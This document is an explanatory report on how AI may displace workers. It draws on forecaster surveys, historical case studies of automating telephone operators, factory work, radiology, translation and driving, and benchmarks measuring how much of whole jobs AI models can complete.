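The experts thought about 30 of the 70 jobs were at risk, and the non-experts about 36. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI experts, 2065 among the robotics experts and 2039 among the non-experts. Walsh regarded these results as consistent, since the group that expected HLMI later also thought fewer jobs were at risk.

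But the relationship is weak. The non-experts expected HLMI more than twenty years earlier than the experts did, yet classified only about six more occupations as at risk. The two groups also differed in many other ways, including how much they knew about the technology. The two-decade period ended in about 2037, before any group's median date for HLMI, so even the experts thought that machines might take over more than 40% of the 70 occupations long before they could do everything. This gives some support to the view that displacement can begin well before general AI. However, classifying an occupation as "at risk" is not a prediction that employers will replace anyone, and Frey and Osborne did not choose the 70 occupations to represent the whole economy.

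### A survey that separates pace from effects

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, designed a survey to separate beliefs about the pace of AI from beliefs about its economic effects. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 who work on policy), 401 members of the American public and 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it.

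Participants considered three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere that human drivers can.
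- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory.

Karger and colleagues gave participants scenarios in which an ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. They told participants that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties might delay its use. Each participant gave a probability for each scenario, then forecast economic outcomes for 2030 and 2050, both overall and assuming each scenario came true.

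On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Yet their median forecast was for economic growth of 2.5% a year, close to the recent rate. Their reasons included slow adoption, an ageing population and limited supplies of energy and chips.

For jobs, the main measure was the labour-force participation rate, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The median forecasts for 2050 were:

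| Group | Average probability of rapid progress | Overall forecast | If slow | If moderate | If rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 59.7% | 59.7% | 59.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 58.2% | 59.1% | 58.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 18.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 58.0% |

Of all the groups, the public thought rapid progress was most likely but expected it to reduce labor force participation the least. In Walsh's survey, by contrast, non-experts expected human-level machines sooner than experts did and also thought more jobs were at risk. So people who expect faster progress do not always expect more disruption to work.

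Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs. The economists' forecast of labour force participation is 4.2 points lower under rapid progress than under slow progress, which is about 11 million of America's 270 million adults. Karger and colleagues round this down because the method is imprecise. The slow scenario still includes AI progress, however. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, notes that the Congressional Budget Office expects participation of about 62.2% in 2050. The economists' forecast for slow progress is already three points lower, and the survey does not show how much of that difference they attributed to AI.

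The economists expected unemployment of only 6% in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, and the AI experts expected 8%. The economists' overall forecast was 5%. Most of the lost work would therefore appear as people leaving the labour force.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the pace

The survey's most relevant result concerns why the forecasts differ. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts into one distribution and divided its variance, a measure of how spread out it is, into four parts. For participation in 2050, the shares were:

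| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about effects at a given pace | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about effects at a given pace | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the pace | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace | 0.2% |

Disagreement about the effects of AI therefore accounts for about 200 times as much of the variance as disagreement about how fast it will advance. The result is similar among the AI experts, for whom the two figures are 61.7% and 0.7%.

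The economists' answers suggest why the last figure is so small. The middle half of them gave rapid progress a probability between 6.7% and 20%. Their median forecast of the participation rate in 2050 is about three percentage points lower with rapid progress than with slow or moderate progress. Raising the probability from 6.7% to 20% therefore lowers the expected rate by only about 0.4 points. By contrast, when the economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their best guesses spanned ten points, from 50% to 60%.

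The method can give a different result. In an example from Karger and colleagues, two imaginary forecasters both expect rapid AI progress to increase economic growth greatly, but one gives it a 40% chance and the other 10%. Differences between the scenarios account for 89% of the variance. Most of that share comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty about the pace of progress, and disagreement between them makes up only 11% of the total. The 0.2% is therefore a narrow measure of how much the pace matters. Adding the economists' own uncertainty about the pace gives 3.7%, which is still small.

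Karger and colleagues also warn that they may have counted some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Each scenario combines several abilities, from research to robotics, so two economists who assume "rapid progress" might imagine different machines. One might expect AI to barely meet the scenario's standard, and another might expect AI to far exceed it. Karger and colleagues think the effect was limited, because participants who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. To calculate the variance, they also had to treat slow and moderate progress as one scenario, because they had not asked for a full range of outcomes in each.

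Another difficulty is that the scenarios describe AI in 2030, but the participation forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who both assume slow progress until 2030 could expect general AI in 2035 and 2080 respectively, and the calculation would count the resulting difference in their job forecasts as disagreement about effects. So the 0.2% refers to disagreement about progress over about five years, not about AI timelines as a whole. But the twenty-year gap cannot explain the whole result, because even in the forecasts for 2030, disagreement about effects accounts for 11.6% of the variance and disagreement about the pace of progress for 0.2%.

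### What certainty about the pace would change

Suppose the economists learned for certain that AI would make rapid progress by 2030. Weighting their median forecasts for 2050 by the average probabilities gives a starting point:

*0.386 × 59.2 + 0.474 × 57.0 + 0.140 × 55.0 = 57.6*

If the probability of rapid progress rose to 100%, the forecast would fall to 55.0%, a drop of about 2.6 points. With 270 million adults, that is about 7 million fewer people in the labour force. This is an approximation, because medians do not combine the way averages do. The economists' actual overall median was 58.3%, rather than the 57.6% used here.

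Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist gave a 10% chance that labor force participation would be below 45.5% and a 10% chance that it would be above 61%. That range spans 15.5 percentage points, or about 42 million people. Participation at the top of the range would be only slightly lower than in 2025, while at the bottom fewer than half of American adults would be working or looking for work.

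Knowing the pace of AI progress would still be useful, especially to anyone worried about extreme outcomes. The combined forecasts are more spread out with rapid progress, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, compared with 6.4 with slow or moderate progress. In the rapid scenario, the economists' combined forecasts give a chance of about 14% that participation falls below 45%. A government that became confident of rapid progress would have good reason to prepare for very large job losses, even though its best guess had changed by less than three points.

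### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

The economist Tom Cunningham had drawn the opposite lesson from published forecasts. Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In the forecasts he compared, economists who expect little growth usually assume AI will automate few tasks, while those who expect explosive growth assume it will automate nearly all of them. By this reasoning, Acemoglu might predict much faster growth if he thought machines would soon be able to do most work.

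Both conclusions could be right about the people they describe. Some published forecasts assume full automation, whereas few of the economists surveyed thought even rapid progress was likely. If almost everyone in a group gives an event a low probability, disagreement about it cannot explain much of the difference between their forecasts. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may not represent the people in the AI industry who expect the fastest progress.

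Cunningham (2026) argues in a later draft, *Taking AGI Literally*, that the surveyed experts did not work out the consequences of the rapid scenario. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can, including physical work with robots, and thinks the scenario comes close to this. Yet the economists expected annual growth of only 3.5% around 2050 after rapid progress, compared with 2.0% after slow progress.

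Cunningham supports his argument with a calculation that assumes 100 million AI systems can each do the work of one person and that their number doubles every year. They soon make up nearly all the economy's labour, so its effective workforce also roughly doubles each year. In a standard model in which workers receive two-thirds of income, output depends on labour raised to the power of two-thirds, so doubling labour multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, even if there are no more buildings or machines. That is growth of about 59% a year. Cunningham gives a lower figure of one-third a year, but both rates are far higher than any the economists predicted.

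He also replies to the objection that adoption would take decades, arguing that even slow adoption can produce very rapid change if potential output grows fast enough. Suppose potential output doubles every year, but the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year, a rate that would take about twenty years to close half of a fixed gap. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level, and actual output has almost tripled.

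The weak point is the assumption that firms keep closing the same percentage of a gap that grows so quickly. In the fifth year, actual output would have to rise by more than 50%, and firms would have to build, reorganise and hire suppliers at that speed. People who expect slow adoption think firms and governments can absorb only a limited amount of change in a year, however much more the technology could do. If they are right, doubling the number of AI systems again would make little difference.

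Cunningham also argues that, under his definition, AGI has not yet arrived if there are still bottlenecks where necessary work depends on people. An economist who expects bottlenecks to last for decades might call the same situation a slow effect of AGI. So part of the dispute over whether timelines matter is about what counts as the arrival of AGI. Cunningham's calculation is about output, so it cannot show how many people would have jobs. He allows that customers might still pay more for services from people, such as teaching or therapy, while machines greatly increase the production of everything else.

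### Whether job forecasts moved when timelines did

If beliefs about AI timelines drove forecasts of job loss, the two should change together. The closest test comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of a large group of experts. The February 2026 round included a shorter version of Karger and colleagues' survey.

The median economist in LEAP gave rapid progress a probability of 20%, twice the 10% in the original survey. Both groups had a median forecast of 55% for labour force participation in 2050 after rapid progress, but the LEAP economists' overall forecast for 2050 was higher, at 60.0% rather than 58.3%. The group that thought rapid progress more likely therefore expected more people to be in the labour force. The AI experts in LEAP also gave rapid progress a higher probability than those in the original survey (23% against 15%), but their overall forecast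 was slightly lower, at 59.0% rather than 59.7%.

These comparisons are weak evidence of how anyone's views changed, because the two surveys had different participants. Karger and colleagues suggest differences in who was surveyed and when could both explain why LEAP's members expected faster progress. Doubling the probability of rapid progress should have lowered the economists' overall forecast by only about 0.3 points, so even a small difference between the groups could hide the effect.

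LEAP asked some participants twice to rate, on a ten-point scale, how important AI would be by 2040. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Level 8 corresponds to a "technology of the century", such as electricity, but a rise like this can't be converted into a number of jobs.

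In the same spring survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it happened at all. LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform a top professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and allows it to cost up to five times as much as human labour. An AI accountant that cost four times as much as a human could therefore meet the definition, but few firms would want to replace their accountants with it.

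AI nearly reached some of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 before the survey closed. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on April 20, AI could succeed 80% of the time at tasks of up to 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On May 8, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

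The groups differed more about when AI would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate. The median year by which respondents gave this an even chance was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Progress faster than these forecasts would be a reason to bring an AI timeline forward, but it would not show whether anyone's forecast of jobs was right. The earliest participation forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected are for the beginning of 2030, so nobody can score them for several years.

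## What task-specific automation did to the jobs it was aimed at

Some predictions about particular jobs are old enough to check, unlike forecasts for 2050. Engineers have built single-purpose machines to do the work of telephone operators, factory workers, radiologists, translators and drivers. Most of the operators' jobs disappeared, but there are more radiologists now, and they are better paid, than when a leading AI researcher declared their profession nearly finished.

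### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Every new subscriber could call all the existing ones, so the work became harder and more expensive as the network grew. In the 1910s the telephone company AT&T projected that automatic equipment would cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80%. Callers turned a dial that sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where switches completed the circuit. The equipment handled only local calls, so AT&T still needed people for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

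AT&T's regional companies switched cities to dial telephones at different times, sometimes for reasons that had little to do with the local economy. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences to measure how automation affected jobs. They collected the dates from company archives and local newspapers, and compared census records from more than 2,800 small and medium-sized cities before and after the change. When a city switched, the number of young women working there as telephone operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

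Feigenbaum and Gross traced more than 27,000 women who already had these jobs from one census to the next, using family trees that genealogists had put online because many of the women had married and changed their names. Ten years later, operators from converted cities were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those from other cities, a reduction of about a third. Women over 25 suffered most, and were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Operators from converted cities who were still working had moved, on average, into occupations that paid about 5% less, while their counterparts elsewhere had moved into ones that paid 8% more. A government survey of 78 displaced operators found that a year later the telephone company had re-employed 18 and other industries had hired 33. Many of them had been unemployed for a time and now earned less.

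Young women who reached working age after the change did much better. They were as likely to have jobs as earlier cohorts, mainly because more of them became secretaries or worked in restaurants. Most of the additional secretaries worked in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as firms finding new uses for available workers. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, so it depended on other employers wanting to hire. The limited wage data do not show that young women had to accept much lower pay.

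Each city lost its telephone operators suddenly, but the change took decades to spread across the country. Inventors had developed automatic switching by the early 1890s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in 1919, when the equipment had improved and operators had become more expensive. About 32% of its telephones had dials by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the last exchanges converted in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) argue in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that adoption was slow partly because nearly everything else AT&T did depended on how it connected calls. Preparing one exchange took two or three years, because the company had to install equipment, hand out new telephones and renumber its customers.

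### Industrial robots

Industrial robots weld, paint, assemble and pack without a human operator. Factories can reprogram them, but only for similar manual tasks. Economists had worried about such machines for decades. Wassily Leontief, for instance, doubted that new industries could employ everybody who wanted a job. Between 1993 and 2007 the number of robots in the United States and western Europe rose fourfold, adding about one robot per thousand workers in the United States.

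Simply comparing factories with and without robots could be misleading, because a firm might buy robots when business is good and it is also hiring. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, instead predicted how many robots each part of the United States would receive. They combined each area's earlier mix of industries with the speed at which the same industries were adopting robots in European countries that were ahead of America. In simplified form:

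*predicted new robots per thousand workers = sum over industries of (share of local jobs × new robots per thousand workers in that industry)*

For example, suppose carmakers add 20 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any. The predicted increase is 4 robots per thousand workers in a town with a fifth of its jobs in car plants, and 0.2 in a town with a hundredth of its jobs there. If the first town then loses more jobs than the second, robots are a likely cause, provided that nothing else was harming car towns at the same time.

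Acemoglu and Restrepo found that each additional robot reduced local employment by about six workers. Some of these were builders and shop staff, who lost work because factory workers had less to spend. Other parts of the country benefited from cheaper goods, so the estimated national loss was smaller, 3.3 workers per robot. One more robot per thousand workers also lowered wages nationally by about 0.42%. The areas that later received many robots had not been declining between 1970 and 1990, and the car industry alone did not produce the result. The local estimates are more secure than the national ones, which depend on a model of trade between areas.

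Other studies found more favourable effects. In a 2018 study comparing industries across countries, Graetz and Michaels estimated that robots raised productivity and wages, though they also reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. Feigenbaum and Gross cite three studies in which automation could increase employment at the firms that adopted it. These findings can be compatible with local job losses. For example, a firm with robots might hire 50 people because it has taken customers from a rival in the same town, which dismisses 80. A study of the first firm would find growth even though the town had lost 30 jobs overall.

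Even the pessimistic estimate is far below mass displacement. If each robot eliminated 3.3 jobs, adding one robot per thousand workers over fourteen years eliminated about 3 jobs in every thousand.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though the longer quotation in The New Republic includes "It might be 10 years". The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction about machines from his advice about training. The advice makes sense only if radiologists do little besides read scans and the number of scans does not grow much.

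The prediction about machines was partly right. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a 2017 model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and by 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most detected only one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have needed dozens of them to cover even part of a day's work. Their accuracy could also fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes more recent systems that can draft a preliminary interpretation.

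Meanwhile, the number of practising radiologists in the United States rose 12%, from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, barely exceeding population growth, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The American College of Radiology reports a 17.3% increase between 2014 and 2023, and says the volume of imaging grew even faster. Radiologists' average pay rose 9% in a year to reach $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Hospitals also ignored the advice about training, and the number of new training places rose by a third between 2010 and 2025.

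The law accounts for some of this. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses made by software alone, because one fault could harm many patients. Earlier detection software had also been disappointing. By 2010 American clinics were using it on about 74% of mammograms, the X-rays that screen for breast cancer. It had done well in trials, but a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics using it did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer.

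Newer software performs much better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Women in the AI group had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

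An earlier analysis of the same trial found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). With the usual two readings each, 100 women need 200 readings. A 44% cut leaves 112, so one radiologist reads about 88 of the mammograms and two read the other 12. If at least one person must read each mammogram, the saving cannot exceed half. It would be smaller in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

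Whether a saving like this would reduce the number of radiologists depends on how much of their time they spend reading scans. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that reading took up 36% of it. If AI saved 44% of that reading time for every kind of scan, each scan would need about 16% less work. If the number of scans then rose by a quarter, as American caseloads did between 2018 and early 2025, hospitals would still need about 5% more radiologists. A reader of the Works in Progress article objected that 36% is too low for a typical radiologist, because the study counted teaching, hands-on procedures and meals as working time. If reading took up 70% of the job, the same saving and growth would leave hospitals needing about 13% fewer radiologists.

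The growth of the profession does not prove that rising demand would protect radiologists from a machine that could read most scans alone, because employers have not yet tried to run radiology with one. Hinton now says that he focused too narrowly on image analysis, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, and he expects AI to make radiologists more efficient. Wendie Berg, a breast imaging specialist, thinks that autonomous AI could still cause "dramatic shifts in compensation", partly because more breast radiologists are now paid by the volume of their work (interview summarised in Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?*, 2026). That would reduce radiologists' incomes without necessarily eliminating any of their jobs.

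### Translators

Translators have faced predictions of their replacement since at least 2006, when Google Translate appeared. In June 2024, Michigan Public (2024) reported that the expected mass loss of translation jobs had still not happened. Employment growth had already slowed, however.

Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, compared 695 American local labour markets after 2010, when Google Translate became available as an app. Translator employment did worse in places where people used it more. In an account of the study published by Convoco, they estimate that employers nationally created about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than they otherwise would have. They also found that better machine translation reduced demand for foreign-language skills in other occupations. People may have searched for Google Translate more in places that were changing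 for some other reason, but a second statistical method meant to rule this out gave a similar result.

Google introduced neural-network translation for some languages before others, which allowed a more direct test. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* examines a large freelancing platform and finds that the number of translation jobs fell considerably for the languages the new system covered. The drop was larger for standardised texts than for creative ones.

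At first, customers seem to have responded to lower prices by ordering more. Lee reported in *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* (2023) that having a person correct a machine's draft cost about 40% less than ordinary translation, and that clients were having more text translated. After a 40% price cut, the amount of text has to rise by two-thirds for total spending to stay level. American translation companies' revenue rose from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, but work for translators did not grow in proportion.

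General-purpose language models then made things worse. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research in which writing and translation jobs on freelance platforms fell after the release of ChatGPT. Some freelancers left, but the number of jobs fell faster than the number of freelancers, so those who stayed faced more competition. New translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. Translators and interpreters' share of American employees is now almost 20% below its peak, and their typical pay is consistently below the national average for the first time. The employment figures leave out freelancers, who have probably suffered more, and include interpreters, whose in-person work may be harder to automate.

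The translators who remain often correct machine translations instead of writing their own. A Czech subtitler told the Financial Times that an agency once offered $5 per minute of video, but cut this to $1.50 when it began sending him machine translations to correct. To earn the same per hour, he would have to work more than three times as fast. Another translator said that careful checking is harder than translating from scratch, because it means reading two texts at once. Many experienced translators refuse this work, and less skilled people replace them. Some companies have started to skip the human check.

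Agencies kept quality at a level customers would tolerate and paid translators a lower rate, whereas the O-ring model would predict better translations from this division of labour. Translation fits the first view of job loss better than radiology does, but narrow software was clearly responsible only in the period before ChatGPT. Since then, narrow translation systems and general-purpose models have improved at the same time, and their effects can't be separated in the employment figures.

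### Drivers

Driving looked easy to automate because most of a long-haul driver's job is one task. Frey and Osborne placed most transport workers in their high-risk group. In 2016 John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. The same year, White House economists estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 million to 3.1 million American jobs, but gave no date.

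When the deadline passed in 2021, human drivers still provided nearly all of Lyft's rides. The number of heavy-truck drivers in the US rose from about 1.9 million in 2016 to about 2.2 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless ride service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by early 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in several American cities. Uber handled more than 200 million trips and deliveries a week worldwide in 2024, roughly 500 times as many. Driverless trucks are further behind. In May 2025 the company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat, but within weeks it put an observer back in the seat at the truck manufacturer's request.

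People usually attribute the delay to rare events, which make up much of the difficulty of driving. A truck driver might cover 100,000 miles a year. A system that needs a human to take over once every 10,000 miles would fail ten times a year on that schedule, and a single failure at motorway speed can kill someone. Many of these events require more than steering and braking. A driver may have to work out that a police officer is waving traffic through a red light, or that a child is about to follow a ball into the road. This resembles the common sense that Erdil and Barnett thought AI still lacked, so one could conclude that automating driving always required something close to general AI.

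Waymo's cars are strong evidence against that conclusion, at least for city taxis. They carry passengers through ordinary traffic with no driver, and they cannot do any other job. The company made the problem easier by mapping streets in advance, restricting where the cars go and employing remote staff to give the cars advice on request. Driving on any road, in any weather, may require much more understanding. But the moderate 2030 scenario in the survey by Karger and colleagues includes driverless taxis that can go anywhere a human driver can, even though AI in that scenario is still well short of surpassing people at most tasks. Driving seems to have required far more ability than forecasters assumed in 2016, but still much less than general AI.

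### Why some jobs shrank and others grew

| Job | What machines could do | What happened to demand | What kept people in the job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | Connect local calls | More calls, but local ones no longer needed an operator | Long-distance calls and enquiries | Young operators down by 50% to 80% when a city converted |
| Factory workers | Repeat set manual tasks | Not enough growth to replace the lost jobs | Tasks that robots could not do | About 3.3 jobs lost nationally per robot |
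| Translators | Produce a draft, and increasingly the final text | More text, at lower rates | Costly errors in fields such as law and medicine | Share of US employment almost 20% below its peak |
| Radiologists | Detect particular conditions | More scans | Other duties, payment rules and liability | Numbers up, pay up |
| Drivers | Drive in selected places | Too early to tell | Rare dangerous events and limited service areas | More heavy-truck drivers in 2024 than in 2016 |

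Having one dominant task made a job easier to automate, but it was not enough on its own. Telephone operators and long-haul drivers both had one, but AT&T could remove its operators because every call followed the same few steps and a wrong connection only meant dialling again. The harm a machine's worst mistakes can do seems to explain more about which jobs were automated than the number of tasks does. This also fits content moderation at Facebook, where a wrong decision about a post usually does little harm and machines make 94% of decisions.

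Rising demand helped workers only where each additional unit of output still needed a person. Americans made far more telephone calls after 1920, but a local call on a dial telephone created no work for an operator. Each additional scan still needs a radiologist. As in the demand formula, growth stops helping workers once machines do all the work. Translation may be approaching that point for subtitles and other texts where customers accept small errors, but somebody still has to pay for a careful check of contracts and medical records.

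Legal responsibility protects radiologists, but a company can weaken that protection by accepting the liability itself. IDx-DR, a program that screens for eye disease in people with diabetes, is allowed to diagnose patients without a doctor. Its maker promises to reimburse clinics for damages caused by wrong results, as long as they follow the official instructions. If a mammography company made the same offer and regulators agreed, radiologists would lose one of their main protections without any improvement in the technology. But a company would probably make that offer only after its machine had become reliable, so it is hard to say how much of the protection comes from the law and how much from the difficulty of the hard cases.

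Five cases can't settle how much each condition matters, especially since several conditions tend to occur together. The comparison is also unfair because the newer technologies have had less time to affect jobs. Telephone switching had almost a century, while modern image recognition has had little more than a decade. A study of operators that ended in 1915 would have shown almost no effect from automatic switching.

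### What the record implies for early displacement

The weak claim, that some occupations will shrink before general AI exists, is correct. AT&T's switches could only connect calls, yet they replaced many telephone operators before anyone had built a computer. A machine can also reduce the demand for workers without doing the job as well as they do. Google Translate reduced the demand for translators when its translations were plainly worse than theirs.

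The strong claim has much less support. None of the five technologies displaced workers on a mass scale across the economy, and young women in the cities that lost their operators were as likely as before to find work. But operators made up only about 2% of the female workforce, and the machine that replaced them could not do secretarial or restaurant work, so those jobs stayed open to the next generation. People who expect mass displacement from today's AI products think that fewer such jobs will stay open this time, because the model that translates a document can also write letters, answer customers and check accounts. The record of single-purpose machines can't show whether they are right. It does suggest that a machine performing one task well is not enough evidence for their prediction, since CheXNet could do that in 2017 and American hospitals have been short of radiologists ever since.

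## How much of a whole job general-purpose AI can do

Unlike CheXNet, the general-purpose models of 2026 can attempt almost any task that arrives as a computer file, so they might replace people in many occupations without anyone building a separate system for each. Whether they are general enough depends on how often they finish a whole piece of work to the standard an employer pays for. The three best-known tests of this give very different impressions, even of models from the same period.

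### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI on projects that professionals have already completed. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 projects. Each consists of a brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished product. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took more than 100 hours.

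An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that much of the failed work looked amateurish or was incomplete, such as a video that stopped too early. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, the test's other developer. In November, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both its Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Labor Cliff* (2026). The best score had risen more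 than sixteenfold in just over a year.

A 41.3% success rate saves a client less than 41.3% of the cost. A client who tries the AI first and pays a freelancer $200 whenever it fails still spends an average of $117 per project on freelancers (0.587 × $200). The client gains only if running the AI and checking its work cost less than the remaining $83. In July the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. On a $5,000 project, the same success rate would save an average of $2,065 in freelancer fees, which would easily cover the cost of running the AI and checking its work.

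The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It excludes physical work, projects whose results take months to judge, and anything that requires talking to a client, such as customer service or tutoring. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of whether AI can replace a support agent. A score of 100% is also not quite the right standard for human ability, because a second freelancer would presumably not match the first on every project.

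### Work tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more conventional jobs. Its 44 occupations come from the nine sectors that contribute most to American economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work. Other experts then compared a model's output with a professional's without knowing which was which.

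The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and the much stronger models of late 2026 would presumably do better.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared within weeks of each other, but the best score at launch was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The gap is partly due to the kind of work each one tests. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as testing tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, at which models were already good. The Remote Labor Index, which they created, has many more projects in design, video and 3D modelling.

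GDPval tasks also begin after someone has decided what needs doing and gathered the information. If an accountant spends the morning discovering that a client's records are incomplete and the afternoon preparing a report, a test of this kind might cover only the afternoon's work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate whole digital professions.

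APEX-Agents consists of tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take a professional several hours. Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% on it, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. That is more than three times its score on the Remote Labor Index. A forecaster could conclude that the model was nearly ready to replace professionals or that it failed at four jobs out of five, depending on which score they looked at.

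### The length of tasks a model can finish

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

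GPT-4, from 2023, has a time horizon of about 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when METR introduced the measure in March 2025, had a time horizon of about 55 minutes. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had earlier found a doubling about every seven months since 2019.

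A time horizon of a week refers to how long a human expert would need for a task, which the model may finish in hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that a model with this time horizon cannot necessarily work unattended for a week. The human times are also uncertain for long tasks. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

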